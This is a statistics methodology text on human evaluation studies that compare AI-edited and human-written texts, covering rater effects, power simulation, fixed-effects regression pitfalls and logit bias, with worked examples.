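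A rater may be strict about one subject, and this strictness cancels only if it applies to every version of the item. In the running example, suppose such reactions account for 75 of the noise variance of 225 and are the same for all versions of a brief. Having each rater read all three versions of two briefs would then lower the standard error from 1.46 to 1.37 points, which is too small a gain to justify letting raters compare a draft with its edit. Riley and colleagues had only six or seven raters per language, so one person's peculiarities could distort their results much more.

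In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) put several versions of the same text on one screen. Professional translators marked errors in ten Japanese translations of each of 38 English documents, nine by machines and one by a person, and scored them from 0 to 100. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average disagreement between two translators scoring the same passage from 20.0 to 17.0 points. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by only about half a point.

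In their averages, the human translation also scored closer to Gemini 2.5 Pro's when translators saw several translations at once. It was 4.9 points behind when they saw one at a time, but only 1.9 behind with three on the screen and 1.4 with four. With so few documents, this could be chance, but translators may also notice some strengths of human work only when they can compare it with an alternative.

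Showing versions together therefore suits studies with a few expensive raters, or studies that measure which version an informed reader would choose. The researcher should still randomise which version appears first or on the left.

### Sharing out the work and rescaling the scores

Many crowdwork sites let fast raters do as much as they like. Riley and colleagues tested whether giving every rater an equal share makes a ranking more repeatable, and found that it did for German, but that very unequal shares worked better for Chinese. Pairs of Chinese raters agreed less than pairs of German raters on the ranking for a single document (a correlation of 0.29 against 0.40), but more on the ranking over all the documents they shared (0.85 against 0.69). So the ranking was much the same whichever Chinese rater did most of the work, while splitting the documents among raters let their disagreements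 over single documents affect it.

Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the disagreements. Another reason to follow that advice is that a ranking can repeat well because it depends on the same few people's tastes every time. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one.

They give weaker support to z-scores, which subtract a rater's average from each of that rater's scores and divide by the standard deviation. Z-scores made rankings more stable, but the gain was often modest unless raters had unequal workloads or had judged different systems. In the running example, subtracting Ana's average doesn't change the comparison, because she reads two texts of each version. Dividing by her standard deviation may do harm, because a standard deviation estimated from six scores is typically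 off by about 30%. When each rater reads only one version, z-scores erase the difference between the versions, because every rater's average becomes zero.

### How ignoring repeated raters creates false positives

An ordinary t-test treats every rating as independent. If one rater who likes smooth prose scores 100 pairs of texts, the test counts those ratings as if they came from 100 different people.

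*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) estimates how often studies with different numbers of raters find a difference between summarisers when none exists. Sixty people first rated summaries of 100 news articles. The articles were split into 20 blocks of five, with five summaries per article, and a different group of three people rated all 25 summaries in each block. Steen and Markert used these ratings to estimate how much raters and articles vary, then simulated studies in which no summariser was better than another. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of such studies. It found one in about 40% when the same three raters judged everything, and still in about 8% when there were 60 raters.

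The running example's variances give similar results. Suppose three raters read the human-written and AI-edited versions of all 60 briefs. Their tastes contribute 2 × 25/3 = 16.7 to the variance of the comparison, and the true standard error is 4.5 points. A t-test on the 180 pairs would give a standard error of about 1.8 and produce a false positive in roughly 45% of studies where no effect exists. With 300 raters and six texts each, a t-test that treated all the ratings as independent would still produce a false positive in about 8% of such studies, mainly because it ignores that each text was rated by ten people.

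Steen and Markert suggest either using a model that includes raters and items, or averaging the ratings until the averages are independent. Averaging requires fixed groups. If the briefs in the running example were never reshuffled, each of the ten groups would give one difference between versions, and no two groups would share a rater or brief. An ordinary t-test on those ten differences would be valid, but with so few of them it would detect the 4-point effect in about 69% of studies, compared with 78% for an analysis that uses the known variances.

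Readers can't judge any of this unless researchers report which raters rated which texts. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 evaluations of summaries, and only 26 described the assignment in full.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in tests of how well AI models match human labels. In one dataset, 123 people had judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The study repeatedly resampled these ratings to compare a model that matched the raters with a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation, but 0.045 when it kept the same raters across conversations. In another dataset, separate raters had labelled each batch of 20 comments. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for significance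 from 500 to 2,500 on some measures and to 1,000 on others.

### Why more raters cannot replace more items

Hiring more raters reduces the error from taste and noise, but everybody still reads the same texts. If the AI happened to do well on these 60 briefs, a million raters would only confirm it. With *R* raters reading mixed sets of six and *J* items, the variance of the difference between AI-edited and human-written texts is

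$$\frac{275}{R}+\frac{72}{J}$$

The first term combines taste and noise (50 + 225), and the second comes from the texts' own deviations (2 × 36). The table gives the standard error in points.

| Items | 100 raters | 300 raters | 1,000 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With ten items, the standard error can't fall below √(72/10), or about 2.7 points, even with unlimited raters, so fewer than a third of such studies would detect the 4-point effect. An estimate would have to exceed 5.3 points to be significant, so every study that found a significant benefit from editing would overestimate it. With 60 items, the minimum standard error is about 1.1 points.

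Doubling the running example's 60 briefs to 120 would improve precision as much as hiring about 570 more raters. A person has to write a text for each new brief, which takes time, but the other two versions take little work. If the claim is only about these particular texts, the number of briefs no longer limits how much precision can be gained by adding raters.

If the total number of ratings is fixed, each text should get as few as possible. Spreading the 1,800 ratings over ten briefs, with 60 ratings per text, gives a standard error of 2.8, while spreading them over 600 briefs, with one rating per text, gives 1.0. With real ratings, Riley and colleagues got more stable rankings from one rating per translation than from two ratings on half as many documents. Steen and Markert likewise found that single ratings of more articles gave more power than repeated ratings of fewer, at the same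 cost. With one rating per text, however, the researcher can't tell an unusual text from an unusual reaction to it.

Other researchers recommend many ratings per item for testing which of two AI models better reproduces human answers, sometimes including how much people disagree about an item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) concludes that five to ten ratings per item are often too few. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that the cheapest reliable design nearly always had more than ten. These tests require a good estimate of how people answer each item, whereas a comparison of average ratings requires only a good estimate for each version.

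### Simulating power before the study

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, reviewed 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 language-technology conference. In 69% of the comparisons, researchers had tested 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. Using variances from several large datasets, Card and colleagues simulated how large an effect must be for such studies to detect it. With typical variances, three raters and 100 items could reliably detect only effects of at least 20 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Even with low variances, detecting a 5-point effect with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item. Card and colleagues therefore recommend hiring more raters per item. This is compatible with the advice to collect one rating per item, because Card and colleagues let the total number of ratings grow.

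Their simulation needs seven numbers, which correspond to the parts of a rating in the running example: the baseline, the effect, and the variances for leniency, taste, item level, text deviation and noise. A researcher can take the variances from a pilot and proceed as follows:

1. Choose the smallest effect worth finding, such as 4 points. The effect seen in the pilot is too uncertain to use.
2. Draw a leniency and three tastes for each simulated rater, a level for each item and a deviation for each text.
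3. Build the 1,800 ratings with the real assignment procedure, add noise, and round the scores to fit the scale.
4. Run the planned analysis, and note whether it finds a significant effect in the right direction.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The share of successes is the power, accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.
6. Set the effect to zero and run everything again. If the analysis finds an effect in much more than 5% of these studies, it is ignoring something, probably the repeated raters or texts.

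For the running example, the power is about 78% before any loss from carryover. The researcher should then try less favourable variances. Doubling the variance of taste lowers the power only to 75%, but doubling the variance of text deviation lowers it to 59%. A pilot should therefore cover many briefs, so that it estimates the variance of text deviation well. With ten briefs in three versions, that estimate would typically be off by about a third, even with unlimited raters.

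A study in which people choose between two texts needs about 2.63/δ² choices for 90% power, where δ is the distance from an even split (Lee, 2026, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*). If raters in the running example chose whichever text they would have scored higher, they would pick the AI-edited text over a human-written one from a different, equally easy brief about 56.6% of the time. δ is then 0.066, so the study needs about 600 choices. This assumes that the choices are all independent, with a new rater and new texts each time.

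Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 choices, which is risky for small effects. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 choices gives a preference of 56%, and the formula then gives a required sample of 731 choices. But the standard error of a percentage from 50 choices is about 7 points, so the true preference could easily be 50% or 63%. It is safer to use the smallest preference that would matter in the formula.

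### Set length, breaks and attention checks

Giving each rater more texts reduces the number of raters needed. If the 300 raters read 12 texts each instead of six, the standard error would fall from 1.46 to 1.32 points, nearly as low as with 600 raters reading six each (1.29). The gain is small because the choice of texts already causes more than half of the variance.

Tiredness could cancel that gain. If it lowers every score equally, balancing the positions of the texts corrects for it. If tired raters become more erratic, the noise variance in the second half would have to triple to make the longer set no better than the short one. The greater danger is that tired raters stop noticing differences. If the effect of editing were more than about 30% smaller in the second half, the longer set would have the larger total error.

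Beck and colleagues found a small decline over 50 tweets, which suggests that a set of six or 12 short texts is safe. This may not hold for longer texts such as legal documents, which can take half an hour each to read. But if a set is very short, raters may finish while they are still settling on a scale. A pilot with long sets can show after how many texts the difference between the versions' ratings begins to shrink. The researcher can use the same pilot to test whether a break helps, by giving one to a random half of the raters and comparing how well the two halves distinguish the versions afterwards.

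The time raters spend on each text matters as well as the number of texts. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that qualified raters with enough time distinguished more finely between translation systems, though it attributes this to qualifications and time together. At about 230 milliseconds per word, a 200-word text takes 46 seconds to read. In the GPT-2 study, 42% of the ratings came from hurried crowd workers. If the same share of ratings in the running example had nothing to do with the text, the 4-point effect would shrink to 2.3 points.

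Researchers can look for careless raters by including texts of known quality. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two Namibian languages, includes 5 to 10 known good and bad translations in each session and excludes raters whose scores for them fall outside an accepted range. Adding that many checks to a set of six texts would double the work, and a very bad text could change how raters use the scale for the others. Putting a single check at the end of the set keeps it from affecting the other scores. Researchers can also ask a question about what a text said, if it is equally easy to answer from every version.

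The researcher should set the exclusion rules before collecting data, and exclude whole raters instead of single ratings. If clear texts are quicker to read, for example, a rule that drops any rating made in under 20 seconds would remove more ratings from the clearest version than from the others. After excluding a rater, the researcher should give that person's set of texts to a new rater, or those texts will end up with fewer ratings than the rest.

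## Item and rater fixed effects

Balanced assignment spreads lenient raters and easy briefs evenly across the versions. Studies lose some of that balance when raters drop out, when researchers exclude careless raters, or when a crowdwork site lets fast raters take extra texts. A regression can correct for the imbalance by estimating a separate constant, or fixed effect, for each rater and each item.

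Economists have long used the same method with workers and firms, or states and years, in place of raters and items. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, found that 20% of the empirical articles published in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2012 used it. Bellemare and Millimet (2025), in *Retrospectives*, trace how it became the default among applied economists. Because it is so widely used, econometricians have worked out in detail when it fails.

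### The regression

For a study with two versions, the regression is

$$Y_{rj}=a_r+g_j+\beta D_{rj}+u_{rj}$$

Here *Y* is the score that rater *r* gives to item *j*, and *D* is 1 if the rater read the AI-edited version and 0 if they read the human-written one. Each rater has a constant *a* and each item has a constant *g*, β is the effect of editing, and *u* is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain. A third version of the text would add another term like βD. The predictions depend only on the sum of the two constants, so adding 10 to every rater's constant and subtracting 10 from every item's leaves them unchanged. The software therefore fixes one constant at zero.

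The constants work by removing averages. If every rater reads every item, the researcher can do this by hand. From each value of *D*, subtract the rater's average and the item's average, then add back the overall average, because the two subtractions removed it twice:

$$\tilde D_{rj}=D_{rj}-\bar D_r-\bar D_j+\bar D$$

The result is positive when the rater read an edited text more often than that rater's and that item's averages would predict. The estimated effect is then

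$$\hat\beta=\frac{\sum \tilde D_{rj}\,Y_{rj}}{\sum \tilde D_{rj}^2}$$

This is an ordinary regression of the scores on the version deviations. Converting the scores to deviations first gives the same answer. When raters read only some of the items, as in the running example, the deviations have no such short formula, but software can find them by alternately subtracting rater averages and item averages until both are zero.

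### A case worked by hand

In a separate invented study, small enough to check by hand, three raters each read three items, some human-written (H) and some AI-edited (E). The ratings have no noise, and editing raises every text's rating by exactly 5 points.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 70 (H) | 60 (H) | 55 (E) | 61.7 |
| Rater B | 60 (H) | 55 (E) | 45 (E) | 53.3 |
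| Rater C | 55 (E) | 45 (E) | 30 (H) | 43.3 |
| Average | 61.7 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 52.8 |

The five edited texts average 51 and the four human-written ones average 55, so the raw difference is −4. Editing appears to lower ratings because A, the most lenient rater, read mostly human-written texts, and most raters of item 1, the easiest item, read its human-written version.

With rater constants alone, the comparison is between each rater's scores for edited texts and the same rater's scores for human-written ones. A gives the edited text 55 and the human-written texts an average of 65, a difference of −10. For B, the figures are 50 and 60, also a difference of −10. For C, they are 50 and 30, a difference of +20. The three differences count equally and average 0. This removes leniency but not item difficulty, because A's only edited text and C's only human-written text were both on the hardest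 item.

Item constants alone fail in the same way. The edited texts score 10 points lower on item 1, 10 lower on item 2 and 20 higher on item 3. These differences again average 0, because the raters of the edited texts differed in leniency from the raters of the human-written texts.

With both sets of constants, the estimate is +5. The next table gives the version deviation in each cell, followed by the score deviation.

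| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | −0.11, −0.56 | −0.44, −2.22 | 0.56, 2.78 |
| Rater B | −0.44, −2.22 | 0.22, 1.11 | 0.22, 1.11 |
| Rater C | 0.56, 2.78 | 0.22, 1.11 | −0.78, −3.89 |

Every score deviation is five times the version deviation beside it. With real data, the points would scatter around a line with slope β.

Four of the cells illustrate the logic. Rater A read the human-written versions of items 1 and 2 and scored item 2 ten points lower. Rater B read the human-written version of item 1 and the edited version of item 2, and scored item 2 only five points lower. Under the method's main assumption, that the two items differ by the same amount for both raters, the edit raised item 2's score by five points.

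### When the constants can be used

A model with rater constants can estimate the effect of editing only if some raters read more than one version. Suppose Ana reads only edited texts and Ben reads only human-written ones. Adding 5 points to the effect of editing and subtracting 5 from Ana's constant leaves every predicted score unchanged, so no amount of data from this design can separate the two. Software may still report an estimate, because many programs drop one of the overlapping terms with only a brief note. If the program drops a rater's constant, the reported "effect of editing" is a difference between particular raters.

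Item constants need items that appear in more than one version. If the researcher treats each text as a separate item, every item has only one version, and its constant absorbs the version's effect. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories, either alone or with the option of story ideas from GPT-4, and 600 evaluators each read six stories. Each story belonged to one condition, so a constant for each story would have absorbed the condition's effect. Topic constants were possible, because each writer wrote on one of three topics (an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet) and all three topics appeared in every condition.

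Stories by writers who could get up to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by writers without AI, and access to one idea gave a gain of 5.4%. The results were qualitatively unchanged with fixed effects for the evaluator, the topic and the story's place in the order. That regression also added a term for whether the writer had used an AI idea, so it doesn't isolate what the fixed effects change. The three topic fixed effects also remove very little variation, because they adjust for differences between topics but not between stories on the same topic.

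*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares AI and human notes that add context to posts on the social network X. The post is the item and the note is the text. Each note comes from either an AI or a person, so a model with a fixed effect for each note couldn't estimate the difference between AI and human notes. The study uses random effects, which don't have this problem. AI notes had a rating advantage of 0.104 with a random effect for each note, but the advantage was more than a third smaller, at 0.066, with one for each post. Some of the advantage may therefore reflect which posts the AI wrote about.

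Raters and items also have to overlap. If only one person rates an item, the item's constant fits that score exactly, and the score adds nothing to the estimate. If groups of raters share no items, as when a researcher never reshuffles the groups, the regression can't compare leniency between them. *Estimating Counterfactual Matrix Means with Short Panel Data* (2023) discusses this need for overlap, which labour economists also face when they compare workers and firms. The regression can still estimate the effect of editing if there is at least one group in which the rater and item constants together don't fully predict the version.

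### Raters who saw only one version

Even in a mixed study, some raters may see texts in only one version, especially if the software draws texts at random or people leave early. Their scores add nothing directly to the estimate, because they contain no comparison between versions, but they can still help indirectly. If a fourth rater in the worked case read the edited versions of all three items and gave them 65, 55 and 45, those scores would help to show how far apart the items are, and the regression uses those gaps when it compares the other raters' scores.

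The estimate therefore describes mainly the raters who saw several versions, who may not be typical. *Selection into Identification in Fixed Effects Models, with Application to Head Start* (Miller, Shenhav and Grosz, 2023) shows how much this can matter. Many studies of Head Start, an American preschool programme, use family constants to compare siblings. In a sample of 2,986 white children, only 213 came from families where some siblings had attended and others hadn't. With family constants, Head Start was estimated to raise the percentage who went to college by 12 points. After Miller and colleagues reweighted these families to resemble participants in general, the estimate was 2.1 points, with a standard error of 5.9. Large families were more likely to have siblings of both kinds, and the programme seemed to help children from those families more.

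Parents choose whether to send a child to preschool, whereas a researcher assigns texts at random, so selection is less of a concern in a rating study. But people who read more texts are more likely to see both versions. If half the texts are edited and the software draws them at random, the chance of seeing both is 50% for someone who reads two texts and 97% for someone who reads six. On a site where people can stop whenever they like, rater fixed effects therefore shift the result towards the people who read the most. Raters who see both versions also don't all get equal weight. With rater fixed effects alone, someone who reads one edited and five human-written texts gets 56% as much weight as someone who reads three of each.

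Researchers should report how many raters saw more than one version, and whether those raters differ from the rest. Of the 35 economics papers with a yes-or-no treatment that Miller and colleagues surveyed, only a third reported the equivalent figure, the size of the group that the estimate depended on.

### What constants do in a balanced study

In the running example, a third of the texts each rater sees are edited, and a third of each item's ratings are of its edited version. Knowing the rater or the item therefore doesn't help to predict the version, and the regression with 300 rater constants and 60 item constants gives exactly the raw difference between the versions' average ratings.

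Wooldridge (2021) proves in *Two-Way Fixed Effects, the Two-Way Mundlak Regression, and Difference-in-Differences Estimators* that when every rater rates every item, the researcher can replace the hundreds of rater and item constants with two variables and get the same estimate. One is the share of the rater's texts that were edited, and the other is the share of the item's ratings that were of edited texts. With perfect balance, the first share is the same for every rater and the second is the same for every item, so including them doesn't change the estimate. Baltagi (2023) shows in *The two-way Mundlak estimator* that a model with random effects also gives this estimate once it includes the two shares.

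The constants are still useful because they reduce unexplained noise. In the example, scores for any one version have a standard deviation of about 22 points, which falls to about 16 after the regression removes rater leniency and item levels. The standard error must still account for repeated raters and texts.

Balance also gives researchers a simple check on their data. If the estimate changes when they add the constants, the study isn't as balanced as they thought. Some raters may have dropped out after rating a text in one version, or the data file may list a few texts under the wrong version. A small change is normal after exclusions, but researchers need to explain a large one before they interpret either estimate.

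In an unbalanced study, the researcher may want fixed effects to change the estimate. At the firm in Zhang and Esposito, reviewer fixed effects can separate the AI's progress from the effect of a stricter reviewer joining, because both reviewers scored some of the same batches.

### The caption experiment

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested whether people write differently for an AI judge. They asked 208 people on Prolific to describe 20 images of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges, in 150 to 400 characters each. They told 105 participants that ChatGPT would judge the captions and 103 that a person would. Every caption in the top 30% for its image earned a dollar. Three graduate students and ChatGPT then graded both groups' captions on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were.

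The image is the item here, and the expected judge takes the place of the version. Both groups captioned all 20 images, which let Almog and colleagues use image fixed effects. They could not use writer fixed effects, because each writer expected the same judge for all 20 images, so these would absorb the effect of the judge. Any chance difference in talent between the two groups therefore stays in the comparison, however many captions each person writes. Almog and colleagues could only adjust for demographic characteristics and account for repeated captions from the same writer in the standard errors.

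The image constants couldn't have changed a plain comparison either, because the same people captioned every image. Controlling for length did matter. People who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters against 229, and the graduate students graded those captions slightly higher, at 5.07 against 4.97 out of 9. An extra 100 characters went with about one more point from the students, so the extra 22 characters would account for about 0.22 points. Subtracting that from the 0.10 difference leaves −0.12. In the full regressions, which control for length, expecting ChatGPT lowered the grade by between 12.1% and 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on who or what did the grading.

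Both results are correct, but controlling for length, like equalising it, removes part of the judge's effect. A firm that wants to know which captions its readers would rate higher should look at the human grades without the control. The control compares captions of equal length, but the two groups may have reached that length in different ways. Long captions by careful and careless writers differ in other respects, and image constants don't adjust for those differences.

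Almog and colleagues could have included participant fixed effects if they had switched each person's judge after ten images. But participants would then have noticed what the study was about, and habits from the first ten captions could have carried over to the rest. The researchers deliberately told nobody about the other group, which is a good reason to do without participant fixed effects.

Because all three students graded every caption, adding a fixed effect for each grader would not have changed the comparison.

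### What the constants leave in

Because a rater's constant is a single number, it can remove only what affects all of that rater's scores equally. It removes Ana's general leniency but not her liking for edited prose. Such a preference has the most effect when there are few raters. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of AI in teams' creative decisions, gives an idea of how large the effect of one rater can be. With constants for rater and task, the estimate for one comparison with a condition without AI was 0.486, and it fell to 0.358 when one rater was left out. Both estimates are clearly above zero, but their size seems to depend a good deal on that rater.

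Raters' preferences can also vary with their politics. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, neutral raters gave AI notes an advantage of 0.098, and left-leaning raters gave them almost the same. The advantage was 0.086 smaller among right-leaning raters, or about 0.012. Rater fixed effects would adjust for how generous right-leaning raters are overall, but the average advantage would still depend on how many of them took part.

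Constants also don't correct for differences in how much of the scale raters use. Suppose Ana spreads her scores twice as widely as Ben. Ben's scores for the instructions for boiling an egg and the account of state pensions differ by 16 points, and Ana's differ by 32. The item constants allow only one gap for both raters, say 24 points, which leaves 8 points of Ana's gap unexplained. If only the egg text was edited in the pair Ana rated, the estimated effect of editing will include some of those 8 points.

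A rater's constant also removes context effects that shift all of the rater's scores by the same amount, as weak neighbouring texts might. But it can't restore the spread between scores if one terrible text squeezes the other five together.

An item fixed effect removes what the versions of an item share, such as a difficult subject, but not each text's own deviation. Only adding more briefs can reduce the error from those deviations.

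#### Constants for position

Researchers can also add a constant for each position in the set, from first to sixth. These constants remove any drift that all raters share, such as scores that fall as people get tired. If the order is random, they correct for chance differences in where each version appeared. If each version appears equally often in each position, they don't change the comparison between versions. They work only if every version appears at various positions, so they couldn't have helped in the study where teachers read all 200 human stories before starting on GPT-2's, because position determined the version.

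Position constants don't remove carryover that depends on the previous text. In the earlier example of consistency pressure with two texts per rater, the first and second ratings both average 62, so the position constants are equal and the estimate stays at 3.2 instead of the true 4.

#### Constants as grades for raters

The rater constants are imprecise measures of how strict or generous each rater is. In the running example, each constant rests on six scores, so noise alone would put it off by about 6 points, and the rater's tastes and the quirks of the texts raise the error to about 7. True leniency has a standard deviation of 12, so that error is large compared with the differences between raters. Hiring more raters would not make any one rater's constant precise. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) notes that when each unit has a limited number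 of observations, its constant stays imprecise even in a huge data set.

The accuracy of the constants also depends on how raters and briefs overlap, as Jochmans and Weidner (2016) show in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*. Two groups of raters who share only one brief are technically connected, but the comparison of their leniency depends on that brief. This need not harm the estimate for editing, which combines evidence from all the raters, but a researcher shouldn't dismiss a rater because of an odd constant.

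### When the effect isn't the same everywhere

The worked case assumed that editing always adds 5 points. If editing helps some texts more than others, the regression estimates a weighted average of the effects, with weights that come from the version deviations. Of the five edited ratings in that case, rater A's of item 3 and rater C's of item 1 get 5/16 of the weight each. Rater B's of items 2 and 3 and rater C's of item 2 get 2/16 each. If editing added 10 points to each of the first two ratings and 5 to each of the other three, the plain average effect would be 7, but the regression would give 8.1.

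Weights can even be negative. An example by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille has two groups over three periods, but it works just as well with two raters and three items. One rater reads only item 3 edited, while the other reads items 2 and 3 edited. Suppose editing adds 1 point for the first rater, and for the second rater 1 point on item 2 and 4 points on item 3. The weights are 1/2, 1 and −1/2, so the estimate is

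$$\tfrac12(1)+1(1)-\tfrac12(4)=-\tfrac12$$

The regression estimates that editing did harm, even though it helped every time. This is because the regression adjusts the first rater's score on item 3 partly by the change in the second rater's scores between items 2 and 3. Both of those texts were edited, so the regression treats the large benefit on item 3 as a difference between the items and subtracts it.

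This problem is easy to check for. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) regresses the treatment on the two sets of fixed effects and examines the residuals. In a rating study, a rating of edited text has a negative weight if its residual is negative. In the paper's example, on countries that abolished primary school fees, about 26% of treated observations had negative weights. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found that 40% of the weights were negative in a published study they reanalysed.

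They also suggest scaling the weights to average 1 and dividing the estimate by the weights' standard deviation. The result is the smallest standard deviation of effects across texts that would allow the true average effect to be zero or have the opposite sign. In the worked case, this is 5/0.46, so the benefit of editing would have to vary with a standard deviation of at least about 11 points for the true average to be zero. That much variation is hard to believe when the estimated effect is only 5 points.

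These problems arise from lopsided assignments. In the running example, every edited rating has the same weight.

#### One version leaking into another's estimate

When a study compares three versions of a text, the estimated effect of one version can include the effects of another, even if researchers assign the versions at random within each group (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2021, *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*). This happens only when both the mix of versions and their effects vary between groups.

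Suppose Ana reads four human-written texts, one edited and one generated, while Ben reads one human-written, one edited and four generated. Editing doesn't change either rater's scores. Ana gives generated texts 10 extra points, and Ben gives them none. With a constant for each rater and no noise, the regression estimates that editing adds 1.1 points.

The regression estimates a single effect of generation for both raters, 4.3 points. Ben didn't score his four generated texts higher by that amount, so his constant is about 3 points too low, which makes his edited text look better than it should. Ana's constant is too high, but by less than 1 point. The two errors don't cancel, and the remainder appears as an effect of editing.

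One remedy is to leave out the generated texts when comparing the other two versions. Each rater's edited text then matches the human-written ones, and the estimate is correctly zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also suggest letting the effect of each treatment vary by group and then averaging, although this is imprecise when some groups have few observations of a treatment. The bias isn't always serious. When they reanalysed a large trial of class sizes and teaching aides in American schools, they found hardly any, even though the effects varied a lot between schools, because the variation was mostly unrelated to the mix of treatments.

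In the running example, every rater and item has the same mix of the three versions, so the estimated effect of one version doesn't include part of another's effect. If the mix has to differ between raters, for instance to test whether the share of AI text matters, the researcher should compare two versions at a time.

### Yes-or-no ratings

Raters sometimes answer a question such as "Is this text clear?" with yes or no. The usual model is then a logit, which describes the log-odds of a yes:

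$$\log\frac{p_{rj}}{1-p_{rj}}=a_r+g_j+\beta D_{rj}$$

In a logit, unlike in a linear regression, errors in the constants bias the estimate for the version, and the bias can be large when each constant is estimated from a few answers. Statisticians call this the incidental parameter problem.

The bias is easiest to see with two answers per rater. Suppose each rater reads one edited and one human-written text, and there are no item effects. Raters who give the same answer twice don't help estimate the effect of editing, since a very high or very low constant fits their answers perfectly. Of the other raters, 90 call only the edited text clear and 60 call only the human-written one clear. The odds ratio should be 90/60, or 1.5, which makes β equal to log 1.5, or 0.41. A logit with a constant for each rater instead gives 0.81, exactly twice the correct value before rounding, and an odds ratio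 of 2.25. Adding raters doesn't reduce the bias, because each new rater adds another constant to estimate.

The bias shrinks as the number of observations per constant grows. Cruz-Gonzalez, Fernández-Val and Weidner (2016), in *probitfe and logitfe*, simulated a logit for whether one country imports from another, with a constant for each importer and each exporter. The estimated coefficient for having traded the year before was 34% too large on average with 25 countries and 3.5% too large with 157. With 157 countries, the nominal 95% confidence intervals still contained the true value only 59% of the time, because they had narrowed faster than the bias had shrunk.

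One remedy is conditional logit, which avoids estimating the rater constants. It uses only raters who gave both yes and no answers, and models which of their texts got a yes. This gives the correct 0.41 above. It can remove only one set of constants, so estimating the item constants can still cause some bias. In the running example, each item constant would be estimated from 30 ratings, compared with six for each rater constant.

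Cruz-Gonzalez and colleagues provide two corrections that handle both sets of fixed effects at once. One estimates the bias from a formula and subtracts it, which reduced the 34% bias to about −2%. The other, the jackknife, estimates the bias by refitting the model on parts of the data. Halving the data roughly doubles the bias, so the difference between the half-sample and full-sample estimates is roughly the bias in the full sample. With 25 countries, the jackknife overcorrected to around −30%.

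Both corrections suit data with a fair number of observations per item and per rater. *Debiased Inference for Dynamic Nonlinear Panels with Multi-dimensional Heterogeneities* (2023), which develops a correction for a wider class of models, warns that the remaining bias may still matter when units have few observations. This may be a problem with only six ratings per rater.

It often helps to report the average change in probability instead of the coefficients. In the trade simulation with 25 countries, the average change in the probability of importing was off by less than 1%, although the coefficients were far off. A researcher can likewise report that editing raises the share of texts called clear from, say, 60% to 66%, which most readers understand better than an odds ratio.

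The simplest way to get such a figure is to code yes as 1 and no as 0 and run the linear regression from the start of this section. In a balanced study, this gives the raw difference in percentages. The linear model can predict shares below 0% or above 100%, and it fits poorly if nearly every text gets a yes, but these faults are usually minor for a comparison of averages.

### Ordered ratings

Most researchers treat scores on 1-to-5 or 1-to-7 scales as plain numbers and use linear regression, which assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. Ordered logit drops this assumption and estimates the cutoffs between adjacent scores, but including a separate constant for each rater causes the same kind of bias as in the yes-or-no model.

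Röttger and colleagues avoided the many constants that fixed effects require by using a random effect for each reader. They fitted a separate model for each of their 29 attributes, with whether the paragraph was human-written or AI-assisted as the only predictor. Five attributes had ordered categories. For those rated on 0-to-100 scales, they used beta regression, which keeps predictions within the scale. Its coefficients are hard to interpret, so they converted them into average marginal effects, meaning the average difference in predicted score between an AI-assisted and a human-written paragraph. Their +9.5 for clarity is an average marginal effect, in points on the scale.

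To include rater constants with an ordered scale, a researcher can split the scale into yes-or-no questions, such as "3 or higher?" and "5?", and run a conditional logit on each. This uses the data less efficiently, but it can show where on the scale an effect occurs, which a single average can't. For example, AI editing may turn many 2s into 3s by fixing muddled sentences but produce no more 5s than the writers managed alone.

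## Drawing conclusions about new texts and new raters

Suppose the study in the running example finds that AI editing adds 4 points to clarity. If the claim covers only the texts tested, the standard error is 0.96 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1 to 5.9. If it also covers untested briefs, the standard error is 1.46 and the interval runs from 1.1 to 6.9. Both intervals allow for new raters and use the same 1,800 ratings.

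The difference comes entirely from the texts' own deviations, which add 1.20 to a variance of 0.92. Item constants don't remove these deviations, because each item has one constant for all its versions. Suppose the pensions brief is hard (−8), the writer found a helpful comparison (+6), and the AI muddled that comparison while editing (−3). The constant removes the −8 from both scores, but the edit still scores 5 points below the draft, because the true effect of +4 only partly offsets the 9-point difference between their deviations.

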